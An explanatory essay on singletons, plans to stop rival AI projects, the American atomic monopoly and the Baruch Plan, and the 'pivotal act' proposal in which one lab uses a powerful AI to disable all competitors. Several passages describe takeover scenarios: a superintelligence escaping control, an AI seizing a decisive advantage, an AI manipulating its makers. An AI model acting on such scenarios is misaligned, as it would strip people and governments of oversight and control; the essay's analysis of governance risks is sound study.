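# Stopping rival AI projects and the risk of a single unchecked decision-maker

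## What a singleton is and how stopping rivals could create one

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this sense in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). The concept matters to the debate about artificial intelligence because some proposals for surviving advanced AI require one actor to prevent everyone else from completing a dangerous project. Such a project aims to build either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, or superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Many experts fear that if people lost control of a superintelligence they could never regain it, in which case one careless project anywhere could determine everyone's future.

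A state, a company, a coalition or an AI system would then have to stop such projects everywhere. The worry is that an actor strong enough to do this would be too strong for anyone else to check, and that its values and institutions would become permanent.

### Bostrom's two powers

Bostrom writes that a singleton's powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Whether something is a singleton depends on what counts as the domain. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, and two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

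The definition is broad enough to include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom says a moral code could also qualify. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people follow it and can tell who doesn't, people benefit from joining even if they think the code is nonsense, so it may spread to everyone. If it does, and is detailed enough to coordinate the behaviour of world society, it is a singleton, even without a capital or an army. The inhabitants of a singleton might also pursue quite different goals and elect the people who decide for the whole, as in a liberal state today.

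So a singleton is not necessarily bad. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and some would use that ability well. People in the AI debate worry about a narrower case, a sole decision-maker whom nobody inside or outside the singleton can check. Unlike the subjects of a world dictator, the citizens of a world republic could still vote out whoever held its powers.

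The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers can check one another. Today's world is multipolar. Scholars of international relations call it anarchic, meaning only that no authority stands above the states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could turn this anarchy into a hierarchy. It adds that if the superintelligence escaped control, the AI itself might end up at the top of that hierarchy.

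### From stopping rivals to sole power

An irreversible move is a step whose effects nobody could later undo, such as releasing a superintelligence that escapes human control. An actor trying to stop such moves has to succeed every time, because a single failure would be permanent. Ordinary law enforcement doesn't have to meet this standard, since a city survives the burglaries its police don't prevent. Most of what follows comes from the need to succeed every time.

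It must first detect every attempt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what this takes. This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction through AI. It would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a level that several 2025 models had already passed, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a leading AI chip of the time; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.

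Even this would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a cluster of chips 1/243 the size could do the same work after five years, and eventually a household computer could. They therefore conclude, with visible reluctance, that the treaty must also ban some research, and that governments must monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it.

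Once a stopping actor finds a project, it must be able to overrule the people behind it, who may be a government that never agreed to the arrangement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the United States and China, if not enforced elsewhere, would hold only until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years. The arrangement therefore cannot rest on consent alone. Their coalition would start with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions against countries that stayed out, and could escalate to other means of disrupting a project.

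Some governments would resist, and this is the weakest point in the argument. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone could simply eliminate a great power's AI programme. Cyberattacks might not be enough. Bombing data centres might work, but the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to picture either starting a war over activity that looks harmless. They accept, however, that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw that a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

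The usual answer to the problem of resistance is a decisive strategic advantage. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination. How much superiority that takes depends on the period, since weapons sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 would not be sufficient now. It may also take much more than the power to destroy, since a country that can ruin its enemies can still be open to attack.

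*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that expects the first builder of superintelligence to reach this position. On this view, once AI can do AI research, a small lead keeps growing and rivals cannot catch up. The leader then uses its better AI to develop weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate or missile defences that nothing can penetrate. With such an advantage, it could shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force. Some writers propose that an AI laboratory do this in a single action, called a pivotal act.

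Much of this chain is conjecture, including the assumption that the builders keep control of what they have built. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Others expect spies to erase any lead. But these objections are as much a reason to doubt that an actor could stop its rivals as to doubt that it would become supreme, because an actor that cannot overpower a nuclear-armed rival cannot stop that rival's AI project by force either.

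Finally, the actor must keep stopping its rivals, because the knowledge of how to build the machines remains and a halted project may start again ten years later. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last for decades.

An actor that meets all these requirements comes close to having Bostrom's first power. It can find any serious AI project on Earth, overrule its makers, beat those who fight back and keep doing so for as long as necessary, which makes it very hard for outsiders to remove. If advanced AI is the strongest weapon available, it is also the best means of removing the actor, and the actor allows nobody else to have it.

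Stopping rival AI projects comes close to the first power but falls short of it, because that power covers every threat to the agency and a ban on AI projects leaves several in place. A rival without advanced AI may still have submarines full of nuclear missiles. Generals can mount a coup, voters can change the government, and the stopping actor's own AI can turn on it. Amadori and colleagues note that even the winner of an AI race might not remain stable at home. If the stopping actor is a coalition, its members may also be able to stop one another. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each verify the other's compliance, so the coalition might dominate everyone outside it while neither member dominated the other.

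### Why control of everything else does not follow

The power to close any data centre in the world would not give an inspectorate a say over taxes, borders or schools. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that acts as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions and that people living under it hardly notice from day to day. The draft treaty's restrictions are deliberately narrow and explicitly exempt uses such as self-driving cars.

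*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, treats a singleton as a global mechanism with enough authority to prevent competitive AI development, and warns that such a mechanism might be worse than the competition it prevents. By that definition, any actor that succeeds in stopping its rivals is a singleton. Bostrom's definition is stricter, and anyone who fears that the stopping actor will come to rule in general has to explain how. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that an account of that danger must show how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

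Stopping rival AI projects could plausibly lead to a singleton because the tools for doing so work for other purposes too. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), observe that better surveillance could catch bioterrorists and people plotting a coup, but could also help those in power to entrench their own views. A threat to switch off a country's data centres would win a trade concession as readily as it would end a forbidden training run. The actor enforcing the ban may also be tempted to treat its opponents as dangers to the world, because anyone who weakened it would weaken the ban.

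Whether stopping rivals creates a singleton depends largely on whether the actor also stops itself. An actor that uses its own superior AI to hold others back keeps that AI and whatever wealth and military strength it produces. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes how an actor in control of indispensable chips, models or services could dictate terms to governments and whole industries. Members of the draft treaty's coalition would also halt their own progress, so they would not gain this kind of advantage over others.

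Stead and Hobbs divide the process of extreme power concentration into three parts: an actor acquires power through AI, uses it to disempower most people, and entrenches the result so that nobody can contest or reverse it. Stopping rivals belongs to the first part. AI could also make entrenchment easier. Heads of state have always needed generals, officials and police chiefs, who could desert them, and a population whose labour had value. Loyal AI systems could replace those subordinates and make the population's labour unnecessary. The second of Bostrom's powers becomes much easier to seize once the actor that stops its rivals no longer needs people who might refuse to help.

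Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty's central facilities and tracking of researchers could serve an authoritarian government. They answer that the present course is worse, because it may give between one and ten people control of superintelligence, with few means of preventing permanent authoritarian rule. This comparison between a halt and a race is fair, but it does not show that a halt is safe. To make a halt safer, they propose multilateral control, narrow legal authority and transparency.

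### When an arrangement becomes permanent

Lock-in is the state in which values or institutions have become so entrenched that they last for a very long time. *What is lock in* includes a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, under which an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they are stable. Stability matters because a singleton whose inhabitants regularly changed its aims would keep its supremacy but lock in very little.

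Human regimes have not met that condition for long, because rulers die and followers lose faith. AI might remove both obstacles. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI systems than from people, and that it could store and copy those systems. Advanced AI might also let people make binding commitments of indefinite length, so a ruler's promises or prejudices could stay in force after everyone who had a reason for them had died.

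Lock-in gives up option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists have a precise version of this idea for environmental decisions, which the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains with a forest. The owner can clear it for farmland now or wait. Clearing is irreversible, and the value of the standing forest is uncertain because it may or may not hold useful genetic information. If the owner waits and the forest proves valuable, preserving it yields 320 and clearing it yields 140. If it proves less valuable, preserving it yields 60 and clearing it still yields 140. At even odds, an owner who waits and then picks the better course can expect 230, while one who commits today to preserving the forest can expect 190. The extra 40 comes entirely from choosing after learning the forest's value, so waiting would gain nothing if there were nothing to learn.

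This reasoning favours delay in building superintelligence, since people could still build it later. It also counts against empowering an actor that nobody can remove to stop rival projects, since that choice may be irreversible too. According to the OECD chapter, climate policy involves the same dilemma, because it may be impossible to recover the money spent on prevention or to reverse the warming itself.

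### Four questions for each case

How much power the plan creates depends on what the actor must be able to do to stop its rivals. Preventing one known laboratory from finishing one machine takes far less power than policing every chip on Earth for decades.

A plan to stop rival AI projects may leave the job of restraining the decision-maker to rival states, to courts and voters, to the members of a coalition, or to nobody. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave it mainly to the United States and China, the first members of the treaty's executive council. A small country under the ban would have much less recourse.

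Even a simple ban on superintelligence reflects somebody's judgment about which risks are tolerable and which benefits can wait. An AI system that guards the world would reflect far more of its makers' values, perhaps including some they did not know they held.

The draft treaty has no fixed end date. Its restrictions might end after AI alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, had years of proven success, and after governments had set up strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the technology carefully. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open to debate. They also want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it can respond quickly. The same few governments would therefore decide when the emergency was over.

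## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew this would not last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American science during the war, predicted in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United States could try to stop its rival by war, by threat or through an agreement that bound everyone, and each option had prominent supporters. The episode is the closest precedent for how a state acts when it alone holds a weapon that looks decisive.

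### How strong the monopoly was

The official count of American bombs comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers. A Pentagon fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), cites the Department of Energy's release for the years before 1962, which is a reason to prefer the lower numbers.

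| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Weapons (Gartner) | Total explosive power in megatons (Department of Energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

The American arsenal was too small to defeat the Soviet Union, which planners estimated would take about 400 bombs (*The Sandia Pioneers*, American Diplomacy, 2002). The United States also lacked enough trained teams to assemble the few bombs it had, and for a time technical trouble threatened to close part of Hanford, the site that made the plutonium. Someone who was in the room when President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947 remembered him looking "grim and gray".

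The war plans of these years assumed a long war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the first of them, Pincher, which staff officers drafted in 1946. Bombers flying from Britain, Egypt and India would attack Soviet industry with atomic bombs while the navy blockaded Soviet ports and the United States mobilised for an invasion. The planners hoped the bombing might make the invasion unnecessary, but they did not count on it.

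In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, appointed a committee to work out what the planned bombing of the Soviet Union would achieve. Its report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), assumed that the bombers would reach all seventy target cities. It concluded that even then the attack would destroy only 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and might well unite the population behind its government.

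The next war plan, Offtackle, assumed this verdict was correct. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the historian David Holloway writes that its planners expected Soviet armies to overrun Western Europe whatever the bombers did. The Allies would hold Britain and North Africa, then fight their way back as they had in 1944. Holloway concludes that neither side's planners believed the bomb alone could win a world war.

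The monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage, but it might have become one. The American stockpile grew more than tenfold between 1947 and 1949 and passed a thousand weapons in 1953, so a monopoly lasting until then would have been far more dangerous to the Soviet Union. But American intelligence did not know how little time was left. Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, several years before the CIA thought a test probable. The United States therefore did not meet the first requirement for stopping rival projects, which is knowing how far they have got.

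### The case for threatening war

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was a surprising advocate of using the monopoly, since he had famously opposed the First World War. He believed that only a world government with the strongest weapons could prevent an eventual atomic war, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to such a government. He also thought delay was dangerous, because if a war had to come, it would do less harm while only one side had the bomb.

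Bertrand Russell's position hardened over three years. According to a chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, he wrote in a private letter on 1 September 1945 that preventive war was the only way to save the world, but that he would never advocate it. By October he was proposing in a magazine that a confederation led by the United States should invite the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviet Union still refused after time to think, he wrote, war would be justified, and a pretext "would not be difficult to find".

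Russell (1948) made the case for war most bluntly in a letter to an American correspondent, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*. He had earlier urged the supporters of international control to threaten Russia with war unless it admitted inspectors, and he now expected that Russia would not yield without a war. Military strategists had told him that neither air power nor atomic bombs could yet stop Russia from overrunning Western Europe. Russell added that the first atomic bombs would have to fall on Western Europe, because Russia would be out of reach. He still thought the war worthwhile: "Communism must be wiped out, and world government must be established." The strategists advised waiting a few years, when they expected the West to be stronger and Russia still to lack a bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one less than sixteen months after the letter.

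Scholars still disagree about whether Russell's proposal counts as advocating preventive war. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, says it does not, because Russell proposed a conditional threat meant to avoid war. But in a 1959 BBC interview quoted in The Spectator (1996), Russell said it was "entirely true" that he had advocated such a war, and that he did not repent of it. Blitz is right that the proposal was conditional, but a person who makes a threat while expecting the other side to refuse has accepted war, and by May 1948 Russell expected refusal.

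Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, and Blitz compares his approach with Russell's. Einstein would have invited the Soviet Union to join and, if it declined, gone ahead without it in the hope that it would join later. That approach avoids the war but leaves the Soviet Union free to build a bomb while it stays out.

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, went further than Russell. He said that if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, a remark the legal scholar Jules Lobel dates to 1950. The monopoly had ended by then, but the military reasoning had changed little. Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the argument that the American lead would never be greater and that the Russians might soon have a couple of hundred bombs, enough to destroy the centres of American industry.

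Some officials agreed. In December 1947 a board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini, led by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, urged the government to redefine aggression so that the United States could strike before an enemy did serious damage. Gentile found that the Joint Chiefs passed this on to Truman with the relevant paragraphs in brackets and did not try to discredit it. The proposal never became policy. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", and in 1950 the air force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of the Air War College after he recommended preventive war in an interview.

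*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, gives American moral aversion to starting wars as the most important reason the United States did not exploit its monopoly. It also cites the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less of an adventurer than Hitler. Both explanations are plausible, but it is hard to know how much they mattered, because nobody could offer Truman an easy and certain victory. Francis Gavin, in *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), warns more generally that theorists and historians have failed to explain important choices American leaders made about nuclear weapons.

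### The Baruch Plan

The American government itself proposed international control. A report of March 1946, named after the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal but largely written by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended an Atomic Development Authority. According to the encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan*, this body would promote peaceful research and be the sole owner of the technology. Sole ownership would make cheating easier to recognise, because any uranium plant run by a government would be a violation and inspectors would not have to judge what it was for.

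Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented a stricter version on 14 June 1946. The text of his speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), sets out the following arrangement:

1. The Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with control of uranium and thorium. It would license and inspect everything else, and do research of its own so that it could recognise misuse.
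2. Its inspectors would have free access to the territory of every member.
3. States would face fixed penalties for holding a bomb or bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants, obstructing its work, or running a dangerous project without a licence.
4. No country could veto those penalties. In the Security Council, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China can each block a decision, and Baruch wanted them to give up that right where atomic violations were concerned.
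5. Once all this was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the Authority its full technical knowledge.

Baruch defended putting the American concession last. A country could not give up "winning weapons", he said, on the strength of words alone.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament before controls. Every state would sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Within six months, each would pass laws to punish its own violators. Detailed arrangements for control could follow, and the veto would stay. On 24 July he rejected the American plan outright. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, points out that the new body would have decided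 by majority vote and that the United States had the majority.

The Soviet Union objected that the plan would make the American monopoly permanent. It would have to open its territory, surrender control of its uranium and abandon its own bomb project near the start. The Americans would keep their bombs until a body in which they had the majority agreed that the controls worked, which might never happen. Even if it did, American scientists would still know how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists would not, so only the American side could rearm quickly if the arrangement later collapsed.

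Gromyko's proposal had the opposite fault, because it would have removed the main Western counterweight to the Soviet army before anyone could check for a secret Soviet bomb project, which did exist. Each side was asking the other to become vulnerable first. A fairer timetable might have reduced this problem, but perhaps not by enough. Soviet records in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.

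Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year. In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report built on his plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. A proposal to suspend the veto needed the agreement of the states that held one, regardless of the majority on the commission.

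### Would a front-runner take over?

Bostrom uses this episode in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asks whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would form a singleton. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* retells the passage. The United States could have enlarged its arsenal, then threatened nuclear strikes on any country that tried to build a bomb and carried them out if necessary. Or it could have used its lead to persuade other countries to accept a world authority with a nuclear monopoly and no vetoes. Bostrom counts the Baruch Plan as an attempt at the second, gentler course.

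He then lists reasons why people might not use such an advantage, quoted in 2020 reading notes on *Superintelligence*. People's wants are usually bounded, so someone who already governs a rich country may gain little from governing the rest of the world, and could lose everything by trying. Many people also obey rules against aggression instead of calculating what would gain them the most. They are often unsure whether the plan would work. Conspirators have to fear one another, since a smaller group of them may overthrow the rest after the victory. Conquest also brings losses. In his 2005 paper, Bostrom had already warned about the losses and risks of creating a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power.

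An AI might lack several of these restraints. If more resources always served its goal, it would never have enough. It might also be indifferent to risk. A commenter on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) suggests that the United States would probably have refused an even chance of world supremacy or destruction, but that such an AI might accept it. Copies of a single AI that share a goal also have less reason to betray one another than human conspirators do. And a superintelligence might find ways to win that do far less damage than a nuclear war. Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage to form a singleton.

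This conclusion is sound for an AI that has such goals and acts on its own. It applies less well to people who control a powerful AI, because they may keep their scruples and their fear of losing. The atomic case does not show how strong those scruples are. According to the same reading notes, Bostrom treats the United States as having had a decisive advantage after the war and holding back because of the moral, economic, political and human consequences of using it, but the Harmon committee's findings suggest that it never had that advantage.

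Researchers also disagree about whether an AI project could get a decisive lead. According to Grace's summary, leading projects in several historical cases were between a few months and a few years ahead, so the four-year atomic lead was long by comparison. It achieved little partly because bombs needed scarce plutonium and took years to accumulate. A trained AI can run at once on every suitable chip its owner has, so a short lead might matter more. In the same post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that new technologies usually spread before a small group can dominate with them. He calculates that a team with a billion dollars would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The largest AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars, so they would need a smaller jump, but they would still have to make it before others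 caught up.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

States eventually accepted a much weaker arrangement than Baruch's Authority. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five agree to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline.

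This takes far less power than either earlier scheme. The agency's inspectors mainly check what governments declare and report what they find, whereas Russell's alliance would have needed to defeat the Soviet Union, and Baruch's Authority would have needed control of mines and plants on every continent. But a ban on irreversible moves would have to fail less often than the treaty has. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Governments have tolerated these failures because, dangerous as another country's bomb is, everyone else can still respond to it.

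The three schemes also differ in who could have restrained the enforcer. After a successful preventive war, only Americans could have restrained the American government. Under the Baruch Plan, a majority of states would have held that power, but the Soviet Union feared that the majority would follow Washington. Under the treaty, each of the five nuclear-armed states faces four others it cannot disarm, and each can veto Security Council action against itself. States without nuclear weapons have much less influence over the five, although they can leave the treaty on three months' notice. Some strategists now hope for a standoff in AI like the one among the five, with each power able to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance.

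Each arrangement would have entrenched somebody's values. Russell said openly that his would end communism. Baruch's timetable put American security before American disarmament, and the treaty favours the countries that happened to test a bomb before a cutoff date. The treaty produced no singleton for two reasons. It leaves its members to govern themselves outside nuclear matters, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on it only after each could devastate the other, so neither was in a position to rule.

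Even though no single state controls all nuclear weapons, the division between states that are allowed to have them and states that are not has lasted. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called for a decision on its future after 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Any amendment needs the consent of all five recognized nuclear states, so each can veto changes to its own privilege. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, the year before the treaty opened for signature, and still held 5,113 in 2009.

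## One AI lab disables all the others: the pivotal act

The best-known proposal for stopping rival AI projects is a pivotal act, in which a single AI laboratory uses the first sufficiently powerful AI to disable every competitor at once. Even the United States, with an army, a vast economy and a four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb, did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. Defenders of the pivotal act themselves regard it as a last resort, and they support it mostly because they expect so little from the alternatives.

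### Why a safe AI would not be enough

The argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later published the draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues. He claims that an AGI with the wrong goals would be fatal and that nobody would get a second try. He adds that chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He expects that two years after the first actor becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. Even if the most powerful actors all held back, weaker ones would gain that ability later unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

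A careful lab therefore can't save the world just by building a safe AI, because a careless lab would build an unsafe one a few months later. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is also safe, but building one doesn't stop the competitor who catches up in six months. While only one or a few actors have AGI, somebody has to use it to take one very large action that stops all the others.

Yudkowsky thinks no AI weak enough to be harmless could disable every other lab. He argues that people can't do this now without AI because their rivals would resist and are about as capable as they are. The lab would therefore need an AI that can do things its makers could not have worked out themselves, and an AI that capable could also kill everyone. The makers would have to run it under conditions where a mistake would be fatal, and trust its design to keep it safe.

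His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors on which most AI runs. He does not propose doing it. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power that a real pivotal act would take, and says that hunting down chips all over the world would be needlessly hard to do safely. He uses an alarming example that he can truthfully disown because he expects every real candidate to stay outside what respectable people will discuss. He also uses it to test proposals for aligning AI, by asking whether they would work on a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. He says many clever-sounding proposals fail this test.

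The argument for a pivotal act is hard to reject if a single unsafe AI would defeat everybody, so that premise is the one to question. If safe AIs controlled by many different groups could contain one rogue system, the world could live with an occasional failure, as it lives with North Korea's nuclear weapons, and nobody would have to stop every project. Yudkowsky expects people to lose such a conflict almost at once, and no experiment could safely test whether he is right.

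### One task, then a stop

A laboratory with this much power could do much more than stop its rivals. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, sets out the intended limit in *Task-directed AGI*. The article describes an AI that carries out people's orders, where each order takes only a bounded amount of effort and resources. Bostrom calls such a system a genie, and contrasts it with a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own. With a genie, people do the long-range planning. They would decide that the rival projects had to stop, and the genie would stop them and do nothing further.

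A genie might be safer to build than a sovereign. It can ask its users what they meant. Its makers can try to limit its abilities to what the task requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Describing one task safely is also probably easier than describing everything people value. Arbital rates the gain as modest, from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

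In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky (2017) adds that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps the next ones from destroying the world. He means the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan looks less violent. This helps explain why his example is destroying hardware rather than talking every government into a ban. Persuasion sounds gentler, but an AI that could do it would need a deep understanding of human minds, and might then manipulate its own makers.

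Some pivotal acts don't involve attacking anyone. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. One of its examples is an AI that copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give each of them about 27 years to work on alignment in a single day. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complains that many people hear the phrase and think only of an AI taking over the world. That complaint is fair, but the copied researchers could only supply a solution. If some laboratories ignored it, somebody would still have to stop them.

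The halt would ideally be short. Arbital's list of candidate pivotal acts includes preventing all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily". Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* compares such an AI to a band-aid because, on its account, the only stable outcomes in the long run are extinction and a superintelligence whose values don't change. A pivotal act would buy time to get those values right.

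In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares, who then led Yudkowsky's institute, accepts that a small group may have to end the immediate danger, but insists that it must not decide how the future goes afterward. He thinks the group should leave that question to some healthy process that allows for moral growth, which resembles what other writers call the long reflection. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals for everyone 2,000 years ago.

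### The day after

If one lab disabled every advanced AI chip outside its own facilities without killing anyone, the surviving chip factories would start replacing them at once. An act that destroyed only chips might therefore delay rival projects by only months.

If the chip factories were destroyed too, the delay would be longer. On average, 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took 682 days to go from groundbreaking to production, according to figures from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported by TrendForce, a market research firm. The average was 584 days in Japan, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the United States. Design and permits take additional time. Semiconductor Digest quotes a factory builder who says the whole process takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, compared with about 20 for one very large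 plant in Taiwan.

These are peacetime figures, and an emergency could raise or lower them. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* explains that permits cause part of the American delay, and a government that had just lost its chip industry would surely waive them. But it might still have to wait for specialised machines that very few companies make. The world can also build many factories at once. SEMI (2025), the industry's trade association, expected work to start on 18 in that year alone.

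Algorithms could improve in the meantime. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, the computation needed for a given level of ability would fall to about an eighth over 682 days. Each of the first chips from the new factories could then do the work of about eight of the chips they replaced. The true gain would probably be smaller, because researchers would have few chips on which to test their ideas. Still, a single act gains perhaps two years, and the next attempt at AGI could need less computation than the last.

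Two years might be enough for diplomacy. In a comment on Soares's essay, the researcher Haydn Belfield pointed out that New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took about two years to agree, and that the ban on biological weapons took four years from proposal to signature. A laboratory could hope that governments would use the pause to negotiate a permanent one. But a private company would have just destroyed some of their most valuable industry, and several governments would want to act against the company first.

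Without an agreement, the lab would have to maintain the halt itself. It would need inspectors or surveillance in every country able to make chips, and a way to close factories whenever it found them. It would also have to defend itself against governments, including its own, which has police and an army and might seize the lab before any foreign government could attack. A lab able to hold off every state would have a decisive strategic advantage. If it instead accepted a government's protection, that government would become the one stopping rival projects and would probably demand control of the AI.

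The single act can turn into standing rule when somebody starts building the first replacement factory. If the laboratory lets that factory open, the act is over, having produced its two-year delay. If it destroys the factory, it has claimed an indefinite veto over every country's chip industry. Hospitals, weather services and phone makers would then ask for exceptions. Refusing them all would hurt many people who never wanted to build an AGI. Granting some would mean writing rules, checking that people followed them and hearing complaints, which is a large part of what governments do. By then the laboratory would have much of Bostrom's first power, the ability to prevent threats to its supremacy, and every government that needed computers would depend on its goodwill.

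In an early exchange on Arbital, Paul Christiano objected that an AI that needs a person's instruction for every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical. He preferred an AI that mostly predicts what instruction a person would give and only sometimes asks. Yudkowsky answered that predicting people reliably is probably much harder than getting an AI to do a job with few side effects and report the large ones in advance.

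Yudkowsky's design suits a single act, which takes only a few orders. Policing the world's chips might take thousands of decisions a day, and Christiano's objection is hard to answer in that case. Either tired staff approve whatever the AI suggests, or the AI acts on its own forecasts of what they would approve. In both cases the AI comes close to being the sovereign that the genie's designers wanted to avoid, and some writers would rather build an AI guardian deliberately than end up with one this way.

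### Critch's objections and his alternative

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch describes how planning to shut down all other AI labs by force would affect an institution in the years before it acted. It would have to hire people who accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would find these people hard to work with and would stop helping. As the staff grew, the sense of "us against the world" would weaken, and recruits with ordinary opinions would be suspected of disloyalty. If the laboratory did get a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence.

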